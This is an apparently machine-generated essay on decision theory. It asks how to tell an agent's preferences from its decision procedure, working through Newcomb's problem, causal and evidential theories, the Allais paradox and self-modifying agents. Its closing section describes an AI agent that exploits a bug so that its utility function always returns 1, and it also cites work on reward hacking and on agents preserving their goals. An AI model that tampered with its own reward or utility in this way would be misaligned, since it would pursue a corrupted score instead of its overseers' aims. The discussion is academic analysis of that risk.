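# Identifying an agent's values when its decision procedure can be rewritten

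## The question and the decision theory it needs

An agent's actions depend on its aims, its beliefs, and how it gets from these to a decision. Decision theory studies that last step and usually takes the aims as given. Anyone who meets an unfamiliar agent has the reverse problem, because they see its actions and have to work out its aims. This is more complicated when the agent is a program that can edit its own code, since it may change the way it decides, and the same aims may then lead to quite different behaviour.

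Suppose an AI leaves a game with $1,000 when it could have had $1,000,000. It may want less money, or want something that happened to come with the smaller sum. It may also want more money but decide badly. If the AI can rewrite itself, it might become a program that gets the $1,000,000, and it would then be unclear whether the rewrite changed what it wanted or only how it tried to get it.

### A small agent

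Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, describes a simple agent that can serve as a running example. The agent is a program, S, that takes a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns a string Y, its decision. Suppose S only ever receives two inputs. In the evening, it learns that someone will study its code at midnight and predict what it will do the next day. It can answer "keep" or supply a new program to run in its place. In the morning, it receives a description of two boxes and answers "one" or "both".

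The *policy* of S is the rule that gives its action after every possible history of observations. For an agent this small, the policy is a table with two rows, for instance "keep" in the evening and "both" in the morning. The *decision procedure* is the method S uses to derive those entries from its beliefs and preferences. Its *preference* is what it is trying to bring about, written as a ranking of outcomes or as a numerical score, called a *utility function*. Here the score is the number of dollars S ends up with. *Self-modification* means that S supplies a new program in the evening. The *successor* of S is whatever program then runs in the morning, or a separate agent that S builds as its replacement.

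On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. This view would nearly settle the opening question, since the AI took the $1,000 and therefore preferred it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a kind of judgement that is distinct from choice and explains it. An agent can want one thing and, through bad reasoning, choose another only if some view of this kind is correct.

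### Newcomb's problem

The game with the two sums of money is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to decision theory in 1969. In the morning S faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the closed box alone or take both. The predictor, who has already left, put the million in the closed box only if she predicted that S would take that box alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which she has been right 99% of the time.

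| | She predicted "one" | She predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| S takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| S takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

S can have the same utility function and the same table under all the main decision theories. Under each theory, S should multiply the value of every outcome by a probability and add up the results. The theories differ over which probability to use.

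Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing S does in the morning can change what is in the closed box, so S uses the same probability p that it contains the million for both acts. Taking only the closed box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. That is $1,000 more for any p, so S takes both. S can reason this way even if it believes the predictor is reliable. Nozick, commenting on readers' letters in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), pointed out that someone who takes both boxes for this reason expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it the better choice.

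Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act that gives the highest expected utility once it conditions on having chosen it. If S takes one box, that is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so the closed box is 99% likely to be full:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

S takes one box. The predictor could be much less accurate than this, since the two sums are equal when she is right 50.05% of the time, as many of Gardner's readers worked out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the two theories as disagreeing over efficacy and auspiciousness. A causal agent wants its act to produce a good outcome, while an evidential agent picks the act that would be the best news.

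Under *timeless decision theory* (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever it is computed. The predictor studied S's code, so her model of S runs the same computation at midnight that S runs in the morning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so does the other. S therefore reasons that if its algorithm returned "one", the predictor's model would very probably have returned "one" too, and the box would be full. If the algorithm returned "both", the box would very probably be empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so S takes one box.

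TDT thus reaches the evidential answer by a different route, and another standard case shows where the routes part. In the smoking lesion problem a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, since refraining cures nothing. An agent that follows TDT, or the functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares later developed along the same lines, also smokes: the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so the chance of cancer is the same whatever the algorithm returns. (Some refinements of EDT do recommend smoking, but they then recommend taking both boxes as well.)

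*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), first set out in Dai's post, gives the same answer as TDT to Newcomb's problem. Unlike TDT, it has the agent choose its policy as if in advance and keep possibilities in the calculation even after an observation rules them out. In Dai's version the agent fills in the table one row at a time, rather than all at once as in the usual later form.

In his example, "counterfactual mugging", an agent starts with $100 and a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she asks for the $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have handed over the $100 on heads. If the predictor is accurate, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, and a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An agent that sees heads and updates on it considers only the $100 loss and refuses, while a UDT agent pays.

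### Whether taking both boxes is a mistake

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. The case for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed by the morning. S will get whatever is in the closed box either way, and its choice only determines whether it also gets the $1,000 in plain sight. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary friend who helped fill the boxes and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend would signal "both" whether the closed box is empty or full. S therefore already knows what a fully informed friend would advise, and it is hard to see why it should choose differently just because no such friend is there.

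One-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, but causal decision theorists reply that this is because the predictor gave them better options beforehand. Schwarz observes that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. Similarly, a one-boxer who found the million took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, while a two-boxer who left with $1,000 took the larger sum, since the alternative was nothing.

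One-boxers think the objection that the predictor rewards irrationality misses the point. The only goal in the problem is money, and people who take one box almost always get far more of it. Anyone who calls one-boxing irrational therefore needs a reason other than the size of the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some games reward bad reasoning. A predictor could pay only those who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory as a result. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects an agent to do, however it reasons, so any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million.

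They also argue from advance commitments. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would gladly make a binding promise to take one box. It would decline to make a binding promise not to smoke, because that promise would not improve its chance of survival. If one-boxing were foolish for the same reason that giving up smoking is foolish in the lesion case, the agent should decline both promises.

Schwarz, who defends two-boxing, replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that "doing better" depends on the measure. Among agents who face the same filled boxes, those who take both do better by $1,000. One-boxers may do better if agents are compared over a lifetime, since that comparison counts the fact that some agents meet fuller boxes than others. He grants that the lifetime comparison makes sense for an engineer choosing which rule to build into an agent. But he adds that the answer would depend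 on the environment, since someone might punish agents with the supposedly better rule. He does not think the lifetime comparison shows that one-boxing is rational in the morning.

People remain divided over whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 letters to reach *Scientific American*, where Gardner wrote his column, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. But in a 2020 survey of philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

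An observer trying to identify S's values can leave much of this unsettled, because both camps agree that S wants as much money as possible. But they disagree about whether "both" is an error, so an observer who records it as an error is taking a side in that dispute.

### Telling a want from an error

William Riker, a political scientist, suggested early on in a letter to *Scientific American* that people who choose differently in Newcomb's problem merely have different utility curves for money. Nozick answered that they may still make the same choices among ordinary gambles, which are the standard way to measure utility. We can check S in the same way. When offered a plain choice between $1,000 and $1,000,000, with no predictor involved, S takes the million. This is good evidence against a general preference for small sums, though it doesn't rule out a preference that applies only in Newcomb's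 problem.

S can also show what it wants by rewriting itself. In the evening the predictor has not yet made its prediction, and Yudkowsky argues that every decision theory then favours an irrevocable resolution to take one box, since the resolution causes the predictor to fill the closed box. Causal decision theorists can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on their theory describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing is irrational. A CDT version of S would therefore replace itself with a program that answers "one" in the morning. Yudkowsky stresses that it would do this only to influence the predictor, not to guard against a change in its tastes, since it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout.

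On the figures above, the edit raises S's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so S should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. An agent that really preferred the smaller prize would pay nothing. Self-modification can therefore reveal a preference that the morning's choice obscured. It can also destroy evidence, because an observer who arrives the next day will see a program that takes one box and may find no sign of the causal reasoning that produced it. If the predictor had already made its prediction, S would see nothing to gain from the edit and would keep its code.

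The answer matters to anyone who deals with S. A helper who thinks S wants money will offer it the binding promise in the evening. S will welcome the offer if the helper is right, but the offer works against S if it actually values the smaller prize. Someone who wants to correct S has to decide whether to change its decision procedure or its utility function. Replacing CDT makes sense if the procedure is at fault, but if the oddity lies in the utility function, a better procedure will only help S pursue its odd values more effectively.

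In bargaining, too, conduct that looks cooperative can have more than one source. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her clone each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A TDT agent who cares only about her own sentence stays silent because her clone runs the same algorithm and will make the same choice. Schwarz points out that an engineer could get the same result from a CDT agent by changing what she cares about. If she minds the other prisoner's years as much as her own, silence is never worse for her than confessing, and when the clone stays silent it reduces their combined sentence from ten years to two. If a stranger replaces the clone, an agent who cares about whoever is in the other cell still has reason to stay silent, but a selfish TDT agent confesses if the stranger's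 choice doesn't depend on the output of her algorithm. A stranger who stayed silent because he mistook her earlier silence for goodwill would then get ten years.

The question took its present form in 2009, in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where participants disagreed over whether an AI that runs CDT and leaves with $1,000 is losing or has peculiar preferences. One commenter warned that if we also model humans as perfect maximisers of expected utility, we will interpret every mistake in their reasoning as something they want, and so attribute "crazy preferences" to them. Avoiding this requires some prior view of which choices are mistakes, because any record of choices fits more than one combination of decision procedure and preferences.

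## Testing whether a procedure and a preference are equivalent

Two descriptions of an agent are *behaviourally equivalent* over a range of situations if they give the same policy in all of them. In the 2009 dispute, one description of the AI that leaves with $1,000 combined an ordinary wish for money with causal decision theory. The rival description explained the AI's odd choice by giving it unusual preferences. Whether two such descriptions are equivalent depends on which situations count and on what a preference may refer to. If a preference may refer to anything, some preference will always fit the agent's behaviour, in Newcomb's problem or any other.

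### Any policy maximises some utility function

Any policy maximises a utility function that scores a complete history 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, because an agent that follows the policy always gets the highest score available. If S answers "keep" in the evening and "both" in the morning, the function gives 1 to that history and 0 to all others. If S had taken one box instead, we could change the function to reward that answer, and S would again be a perfect maximiser. CDT, EDT and TDT agree about what S should do under such a function, because the score depends only on S's own answers.

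*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning, where an agent collects a numerical reward as it moves through an environment. For any environment and any policy, some reward function makes that policy optimal. If the policy never randomises, some reward function makes it the only optimal policy.

The result holds even for things that are not agents, such as a stone. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object in the universe maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. So we learn nothing about S from the fact that some utility function fits its choices. We also can't use this function to predict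 what S will do tomorrow, because we would have to know that before we could write the function down.

Restrictions change this quickly. Suppose an agent walks through two rooms, presses a red or a green button in each, and adds up its rewards. If green gives a higher reward than red in the second room, it does so by the same amount whatever the agent pressed in the first. No reward function of this kind fits an agent that wants the two colours to match, unless the second room somehow records the earlier press. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a similar example with four policies. After the paper removes a symmetry, there are 12 strict rankings of the four, and reward functions can represent only six of them, although they can rank any one of the policies first.

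*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) adds an axiom that the route to a state does not affect how the agent ranks what may follow. If this axiom holds and the values of all policies exist, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The button-matcher violates the axiom, because it would do worse if it ignored the past. So once we specify what a preference may depend on, whether we can redescribe a policy as a preference is a substantive question.

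### A causal agent with a taste for one box

Suppose an observer sees a version of S take one box. S may want money and follow EDT, or it may follow CDT and also value the act of taking only the closed box at b dollars. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, M the sum in the closed box if it is full, and s the sum in the open box.

The EDT agent compares these amounts:

One box: p × M

Both boxes: (1 − p) × M + s

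It takes one box when (2p − 1) × M is greater than s. The CDT agent uses the same probability q that the closed box is full for both acts:

One box: q × M + b

Both boxes: q × M + s

The CDT agent takes one box when its bonus b is greater than s. In the standard problem s is $1,000, so a CDT agent with any bonus above $1,000 does what the EDT agent does. An observer who sees only this problem cannot distinguish a CDT agent with a $2,000 bonus from one with a $2,000,000 bonus, or either of them from an EDT agent.

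Other versions of the problem separate them. In the table M is always $1,000,000.

| Accuracy | Open box | EDT | CDT, bonus $2,000 | CDT, bonus $980,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1,000 | one | one | one |
| 99% | $500,000 | one | both | one |
| 60% | $500,000 | both | both | one |
| 50% | $1,000 | both | one | one |

The last row is the easiest experiment to run. At 50% accuracy, the prediction is no better than chance, so an agent's choice is no evidence about whether the closed box is full. An EDT agent therefore takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000, while an agent with a fixed preference for taking one box leaves the $1,000 behind.

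If only the sum in the open box, s, varies, while p stays at 0.99 and M at $1,000,000, the CDT agent matches EDT for every s only if its bonus is exactly $980,000. As s rises, the agent switches to taking both boxes too early if the bonus is smaller and too late if it is larger. If p and M also vary, no fixed bonus works. For every accuracy above 50%, the bonus has to equal (2p − 1) × M. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the problem at 90% accuracy, where EDT values one box at $900,000 and both at $101,000. In that case the bonus would have to be $800,000.

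We can see where this expression comes from by subtracting one theory from the other. EDT weights each outcome by the probability of its state given the act, and CDT by the probability of the state on its own. For any act, the gap between the theories is therefore the sum, over all states, of

value of the outcome × (probability of the state given the act − probability of the state).

Suppose we give a CDT agent a bonus for each act equal to the act's evidential expected utility minus its causal expected utility. The agent then ranks acts exactly as EDT does, in every problem. In Newcomb's problem, let p be the predictor's accuracy, M the utility of the opaque box's contents when it is full, and q the agent's unconditional probability that it is full. The bonus is (p − q) × M for taking one box and (1 − p − q) × M for taking both. The difference is (2p − 1) × M, which doesn't depend on q.

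So there is a preference that makes a CDT agent equivalent to an EDT agent everywhere, but it contains the evidential calculation. S would have to grow fonder of taking one box as it learned that the predictor was better, and lose the taste entirely on hearing that a coin had filled the box. Neither a wish for money nor an ordinary liking for closed boxes varies like that. (Yudkowsky's complaint in 2009 about preferences with no compact description was of this kind.)

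The formula with p in it is still too simple. Suppose the closed box has a glass lid, so S can see the million. An EDT agent now takes both boxes, since its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. A CDT agent whose bonus depends on the predictor's accuracy still doesn't take the $1,000. To match EDT, the bonus must depend on the probabilities S has after looking. Imitating TDT requires a different bonus, which must equal the EDT bonus in the ordinary Newcomb problem but be zero in the smoking lesion case, even though the act is correlated with something valuable in both. The "preference" would then have to depend on which correlations arise because something else runs the agent's algorithm.

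### Putting the difference into beliefs

A CDT agent can also take one box without valuing that act for its own sake, if its beliefs change. For example, if the predictor fully simulates S, the S now deliberating may be that simulation.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine this idea in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If S is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the closed box. If S is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. If S gives each possibility a credence of one half, the expected gain from one-boxing over two-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. At these stakes, one-boxing is better whenever S's credence in being simulated is above about one in a thousand.

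The argument also makes an assumption about preferences, namely that a simulated S cares about the real payout. A simulated S never spends any money, so if it cares only about money that it will itself receive, it has no reason to fill a box for somebody else. Its wish "that I get money" would have to become "that the S outside the simulation gets money". Nobody would notice this change in an agent that had never considered that it might be a simulation.

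When the predictor is imperfect, the agent's exact beliefs matter. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin, and on heads she fills the closed box at random. On tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only one box. There are therefore two deliberating agents on tails but only one on heads. Philosophers disagree about what an agent in this position should believe. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half, so they assign a probability of one quarter to being the simulation. "Thirders" divide their credence equally among the three possible positions, so they assign it one third.

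Thirder and halfer CDT agents both take one box when the open box holds $1,000, but their choices can differ at other stakes. Let s be the amount in the open box and M the amount at stake in the closed one. For a thirder, one-boxing is better when M/3 is greater than 2s/3, which means s is less than half of M. This is the same as the EDT threshold at 75% accuracy. A halfer needs M/4 to be greater than 3s/4, so s must be less than a third of M. If s is $400,000 and M is $1,000,000, an EDT agent and a thirder CDT agent take one box, while a halfer CDT agent takes both.

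EDT and the thirder agree for any predictor accuracy p above 50%. A predictor who simulates the agent with probability 2p − 1 and otherwise fills the box at random is right with probability p. The thirder's credence in being simulated is then (2p − 1)/(2p), and the condition for one-boxing reduces to (2p − 1) × M > s. The factor 2p − 1, which previously had to be built into the bonus, now comes from the agent's belief about whether it is being simulated. This belief is easier to accept than the bonus because it applies a general rule about copies that the agent could use elsewhere.

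Work by Cooper and colleagues bears on how general the rule is. They study problems in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in many ways, and ask whether CDT with suitable beliefs can recommend the *ex ante optimal* policy, the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent having it. They allow randomised policies, and count a policy as compatible with CDT if an agent that expects to follow it sees no causal advantage in departing from it. Their main theorems cover dependence that varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities, and in all those cases the ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT.

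Worse policies may also be compatible with CDT. In one of their examples, two twins, Dorothea and Theodora, face a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora decides twice and forgets the first occasion. Dorothea's chance of cooperating affects what she expects of her sister. We can model this by supposing that Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea each time and follows the majority with probability 5/6. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. CDT allows her to defect for certain, cooperate with probability about 0.36, or cooperate with probability about 0.88. The last is the best policy available, with an expected utility of about 2.19. The middle one, at about 1.68, is the worst of all.

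CDT compatibility depends only on the slope of expected utility at the policy in question. A policy passes if the slope is not uphill in any direction. A minimum where the slope is zero therefore passes, just as a maximum does, even though any small change from the minimum increases expected utility. An observer who redescribes Dorothea as a CDT agent with beliefs about simulations can show that her best policy is compatible with this description, but can't derive the policy from it. Compatibility is therefore weaker than behavioural equivalence, which requires both descriptions to give the same policy.

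The method can fail when the predictor's response doesn't depend smoothly on the agent's policy. For example, a predictor might fill the box only for agents that are certain to take it alone, and treat a 99.9% chance like no chance. A tiny change in policy can then cause a jump in the predictor's response. Cooper and colleagues prove that if such jumps are possible, there is a decision problem whose only best policy is incompatible with CDT under any reasonable beliefs about where the agent is. To be reasonable, an agent must give some credence to being any copy of itself that may well exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. They also show that they cannot drop their assumption that chance settles each randomised choice independently.

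An agent's beliefs can also lead EDT to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT normally does. Huttegger describes the "metatickle" defence of EDT, due to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. On this defence, whatever allows the predictor to foresee a rational agent's choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once the agent has reflected and knows what these are, its choice gives it no further evidence about the closed box, so EDT recommends taking both. Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation as Eells and Jeffrey conceived it does not reliably make EDT and CDT agree. Huttegger offers other models of deliberation in which the two theories agree more often, and disagree only if the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its choice. Someone who sees S take both boxes therefore cannot rule out EDT without knowing what S believes about its own deliberation.

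### What representation theorems leave open

Decision theorists' standard way to get from choices to values is a *representation theorem*, which shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in 1944. Their axioms include transitivity (an agent that prefers x to y and y to z prefers x to z), completeness (it can compare any two options) and independence (its preference between two lotteries stays the same when we mix each with the same chance of a third).

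Johanna Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* sets out how much these theorems determine. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given and fix the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales. Leonard Savage's theorem also derives a single probability function, but it requires the agent to have preferences over some very strange acts, such as one that would make it equally happy in every possible state of the world, even the apocalypse. The theorem behind Jeffrey's theory, the usual form of EDT, has weaker requirements, but it leaves several pairs of probability and utility functions that fit the same preferences equally well.

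None of this selects a decision procedure. Lara Buchak's survey *Decision Theory* (2016) notes that James Joyce proved a single theorem covering both causal and evidential expected utility. The theorems also show only that an agent *can* be represented in a certain way. Lyle Zynda described an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and who does not maximise expected utility relative to them, but who has the same preferences as an agent who does maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent's degree of belief in anything is the square of the usual one, so that it believes to degree 1/4 that a coin will land heads and to degree 1/4 that it will land tails. If it takes the square roots of these degrees before weighing outcomes, it makes the same choices as an ordinary gambler.

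Whether there is a fact about which description is correct depends on what utility is. Thoma distinguishes "constructivists", who treat a utility function as a convenient summary of preferences, from "realists", who think it measures something in the agent, such as the strength of its desires. For a constructivist, there may be nothing left to discover once two descriptions agree on every preference. A realist can say that the square-root description fits all the choices but is false. To show this, she needs evidence beyond the choices, or at least an argument that agents with desires tend to maximise expected utility.

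Buchak suggests a way to allow for mistakes. If someone usually takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, but one day leaves it at home though she expects a downpour, we look for the nearest set of preferences that satisfies the axioms and read her beliefs and desires from that, rather than concluding that she enjoys getting wet on that date. This requires a rule about which occasions count as the same choice, since otherwise leaving the umbrella at home would count as another preference rather than a mistake.

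### How finely to divide outcomes

The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who would go to Rome rather than climb mountains because mountains frighten him, and would stay home rather than go to Rome because Rome bores him. But if the choice is between the mountains and home, he goes to the mountains so as not to be a coward. His preferences seem to run in a circle, which transitivity forbids. However, staying home after turning down the mountains may be a different outcome for Maurice from staying home after turning down Rome, and the circle disappears if we list the two separately.

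We could redescribe any agent's outcomes to include the alternatives it rejected. No outcome would then appear in two different choices, so the agent's choices could not conflict. Buchak points out that expected utility theory then becomes impossible to violate and useless for interpretation. We could not distinguish an agent that tries to maximise expected utility but makes mistakes from one that has a different aim. We also could not infer anything from an agent's choices in one setting about its choices in a slightly different one.

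Most philosophers therefore accept some limit on how finely outcomes can be distinguished. Broome would separate two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier would separate them if the agent does prefer one to the other, and Philip Pettit if they differ in some property the agent cares about. Broome's rule requires a prior view about what is rational to want, which an observer may not be entitled to assume about an unfamiliar agent. Dreier's and Pettit's rules require knowledge of the agent's mind, which is what the observer is trying to learn. Offering Maurice more choices will not always help, because nobody can choose between being home after refusing Rome and being home after refusing the mountains.

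In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices between lotteries that shows how much this matters. A random draw from 100 tickets settles each lottery.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: risky | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Second choice: safe | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
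| Second choice: risky | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose the safe lottery the first time and the risky one the second time. In each choice, the two lotteries pay the same as each other on tickets 1–89. On the remaining 11 tickets, the safe and risky lotteries pay the same in the second choice as they did in the first. Someone who maximises the expected utility of money should therefore choose safe both times or risky both times.

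The usual pattern of choices maximises expected utility if we treat "nothing, after refusing a certain million" as a separate outcome with a low enough utility. Let nothing be worth 0, $1 million be worth 1, $5 million be worth 1.2, and "nothing, after refusing a certain million" be worth −2. In the first choice, the safe lottery is worth 1 and the risky one 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99. In the second choice, nobody refuses a certain million, so the risky lottery is worth 0.12 and the safe one 0.11.

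We can also leave the outcomes alone and change the procedure. Buchak herself defends a theory on which a rational agent may give extra weight to how badly a gamble could turn out. A simple rule of this kind starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. With $5 million now worth 2, the risky lottery in the first choice is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, and the safe one is still worth 1. In the second choice, the risky lottery is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and the safe one 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. The rule gives the same choices without including disappointment in the outcomes.

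Offering the first choice again, with the certain million replaced by a 99.9% chance of a million, can separate the two accounts. An agent that minds only the loss of a certain million values the risky lottery at 1.01 and the near-certain one at 0.999, so it chooses the risky lottery. The agent that squares probabilities values them at 0.9901 and about 0.998, so it chooses the near-certain one. Someone who favours the disappointment account can reply that losing a nearly certain million hurts too. That may well be true, but they then have to add this hurt to the description of the outcomes, and revise the description again if the next experiment contradicts the account.

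Thoma thinks redescription works well in some cases. For example, a person who has narrowly missed a trip to Venice may reasonably prefer boredom to a film about Venice, and her disappointment is clearly part of what happens to her. Thoma is more doubtful about Allais, and cites Michael Weber's extended argument that disappointment and regret do not remove the conflict. An agent might care that a million is certain, regardless of what it feels, and certainty is a feature of the whole lottery, not of any single ticket. Broome answers that an instrumentally rational agent takes its reasons from what things would be like in each possible state, so a preference for certainty as such would be a mistake. An observer who accepts this will count the usual Allais choices as an error, while one who agrees with Buchak will count them as a reasonable attitude to risk.

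### Moral theories as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers call a similar move *consequentializing*. A consequentialist theory tells people to bring about the best outcome they can. Many other theories forbid some acts even when they would lead to a better outcome, such as killing one person to stop two strangers from each committing a murder. Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that we can rewrite such theories in consequentialist form. The new version judges how good an outcome is by the same considerations the original theory used to judge whether an act is right. The outcome in which I kill someone then ranks below the one in which two strangers each commit a murder, so aiming at the best outcome leads me not to kill, as the original theory required.

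A ranking of outcomes can forbid me to kill one person to stop two strangers from each committing a murder only if it can refer to me. Each stranger needs a different ranking, with the outcome in which he commits murder at the bottom. If we all had to share one ranking in which two murders are worse than one, I would have to kill. Campbell Brown, in "Consequentialize This" (2011), uses limits of this sort to argue that not every moral theory can be recast as consequentialist. If consequentialism means that everyone should promote the same good, theories that give different people different aims are not consequentialist. A theory that allows genuine moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, is not consequentialist either, because at least one of a finite number of options always ranks highest and is therefore permitted.

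Even a successful translation may leave out the reason an act is forbidden. The two versions of the theory forbid the same killing, one because killing is wrong and the other because of the state of the world that would result. That difference matters for identifying what a person values, although it never shows in what she does.

### Stating the test

Anyone who claims that a difference in procedure is "really" a difference in preference should specify the range of situations in which the claim holds. If the range is only the two inputs S will ever receive, many descriptions are equivalent and there is little to argue about. A useful test for Newcomb's problem varies the sums and the predictor's accuracy, replaces the predictor with a coin, and includes plain choices between amounts of money. The test also has to hold the agent's beliefs fixed or specify them, because an agent's belief that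 it is being simulated can affect its choices in the same way as a preference.

The claim should also specify what an outcome may include. Defining outcomes as dollar amounts alone is restrictive. If outcomes also include the act that obtained the dollars, the preference can assign a fixed bonus to that act. If they may include the agent's own probabilities or the whole history, some preference can reproduce any procedure, so the claim of equivalence is true but uninformative.

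We can then ask how the length of the description grows as we include more situations. For S's two-row table, the trivial utility function is as short as any alternative, but it needs another entry for every new situation. "More dollars are better" stays the same length, as does the CDT or EDT rule that goes with it. The count has to cover preference, beliefs and procedure together, because otherwise an observer could keep the preference short by moving the table into the procedure. The same freedom causes problems when one tries to infer a planner and a reward from behaviour alone. Length is only a guide, since it depends somewhat on the language of the description, and an agent may simply have complicated tastes.

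Suppose someone claims that the AI that takes both boxes follows EDT and has a liking for taking both, worth c dollars. At 99% accuracy and with the usual sums, EDT expects $979,000 more from taking only the closed box, so c must be greater than that. A liking worth $1,500,000 would be enough, but not if the closed box might hold $2,000,000, because the difference would then be $1,959,000. A CDT agent that wants money and does not think it may be a simulation takes both boxes however large the prize. If the AI keeps taking both at $2,000,000 and at $20,000,000, and still prefers more money to less in plain choices, then c has to rise with every increase in the prize for the claim to fit its choices. CDT and a desire for money explain the same choices without any adjustment.

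## Checking whether values survive self-modification

Testing S on Newcomb's problem with different sums and predictor accuracies takes many trials, and S may rewrite itself between them. A choice S makes on Tuesday is evidence of what it wanted on Monday only if its values survived any rewriting in between.

The standard argument that an agent's values would survive self-modification is that an agent considering a new utility function has not adopted it yet, so it judges the change by the function it has now. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone. If someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill, he predicts that he would kill people after taking it. He rates that outcome very low, so he refuses the pill.

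Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in 2008 that almost any agent has a reason to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue it. The argument depends on the agent predicting what its successor will do and judging the result by its current utility function, and some agents do neither.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn the argument into a theorem. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the name of the policy it will follow at the next step. The world then returns an observation. An agent that names its present policy leaves itself alone, as S does when it answers "keep" in the evening. (Some policies have no name, because there are always more policies than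 names for them. Computer programs are a natural set of names.)

The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later steps by multiplying the score of a step n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The total it can expect is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In a variant of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead of its next policy, and the successor does whatever is best by that function. Both versions assume *modification-independence*, meaning that the agent's utilities and its beliefs about what it will observe depend on what it has done in the world but not on how it has rewritten itself.

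Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to evaluate a rewrite. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its policy would stay the same. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what its successor would do.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug: typing a certain command makes its utility function always return 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent expects to score 0.5 per step by playing chess. A successor with the changed utility function would have no reason to play well, and would score 0.1 per step by the original function.

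| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
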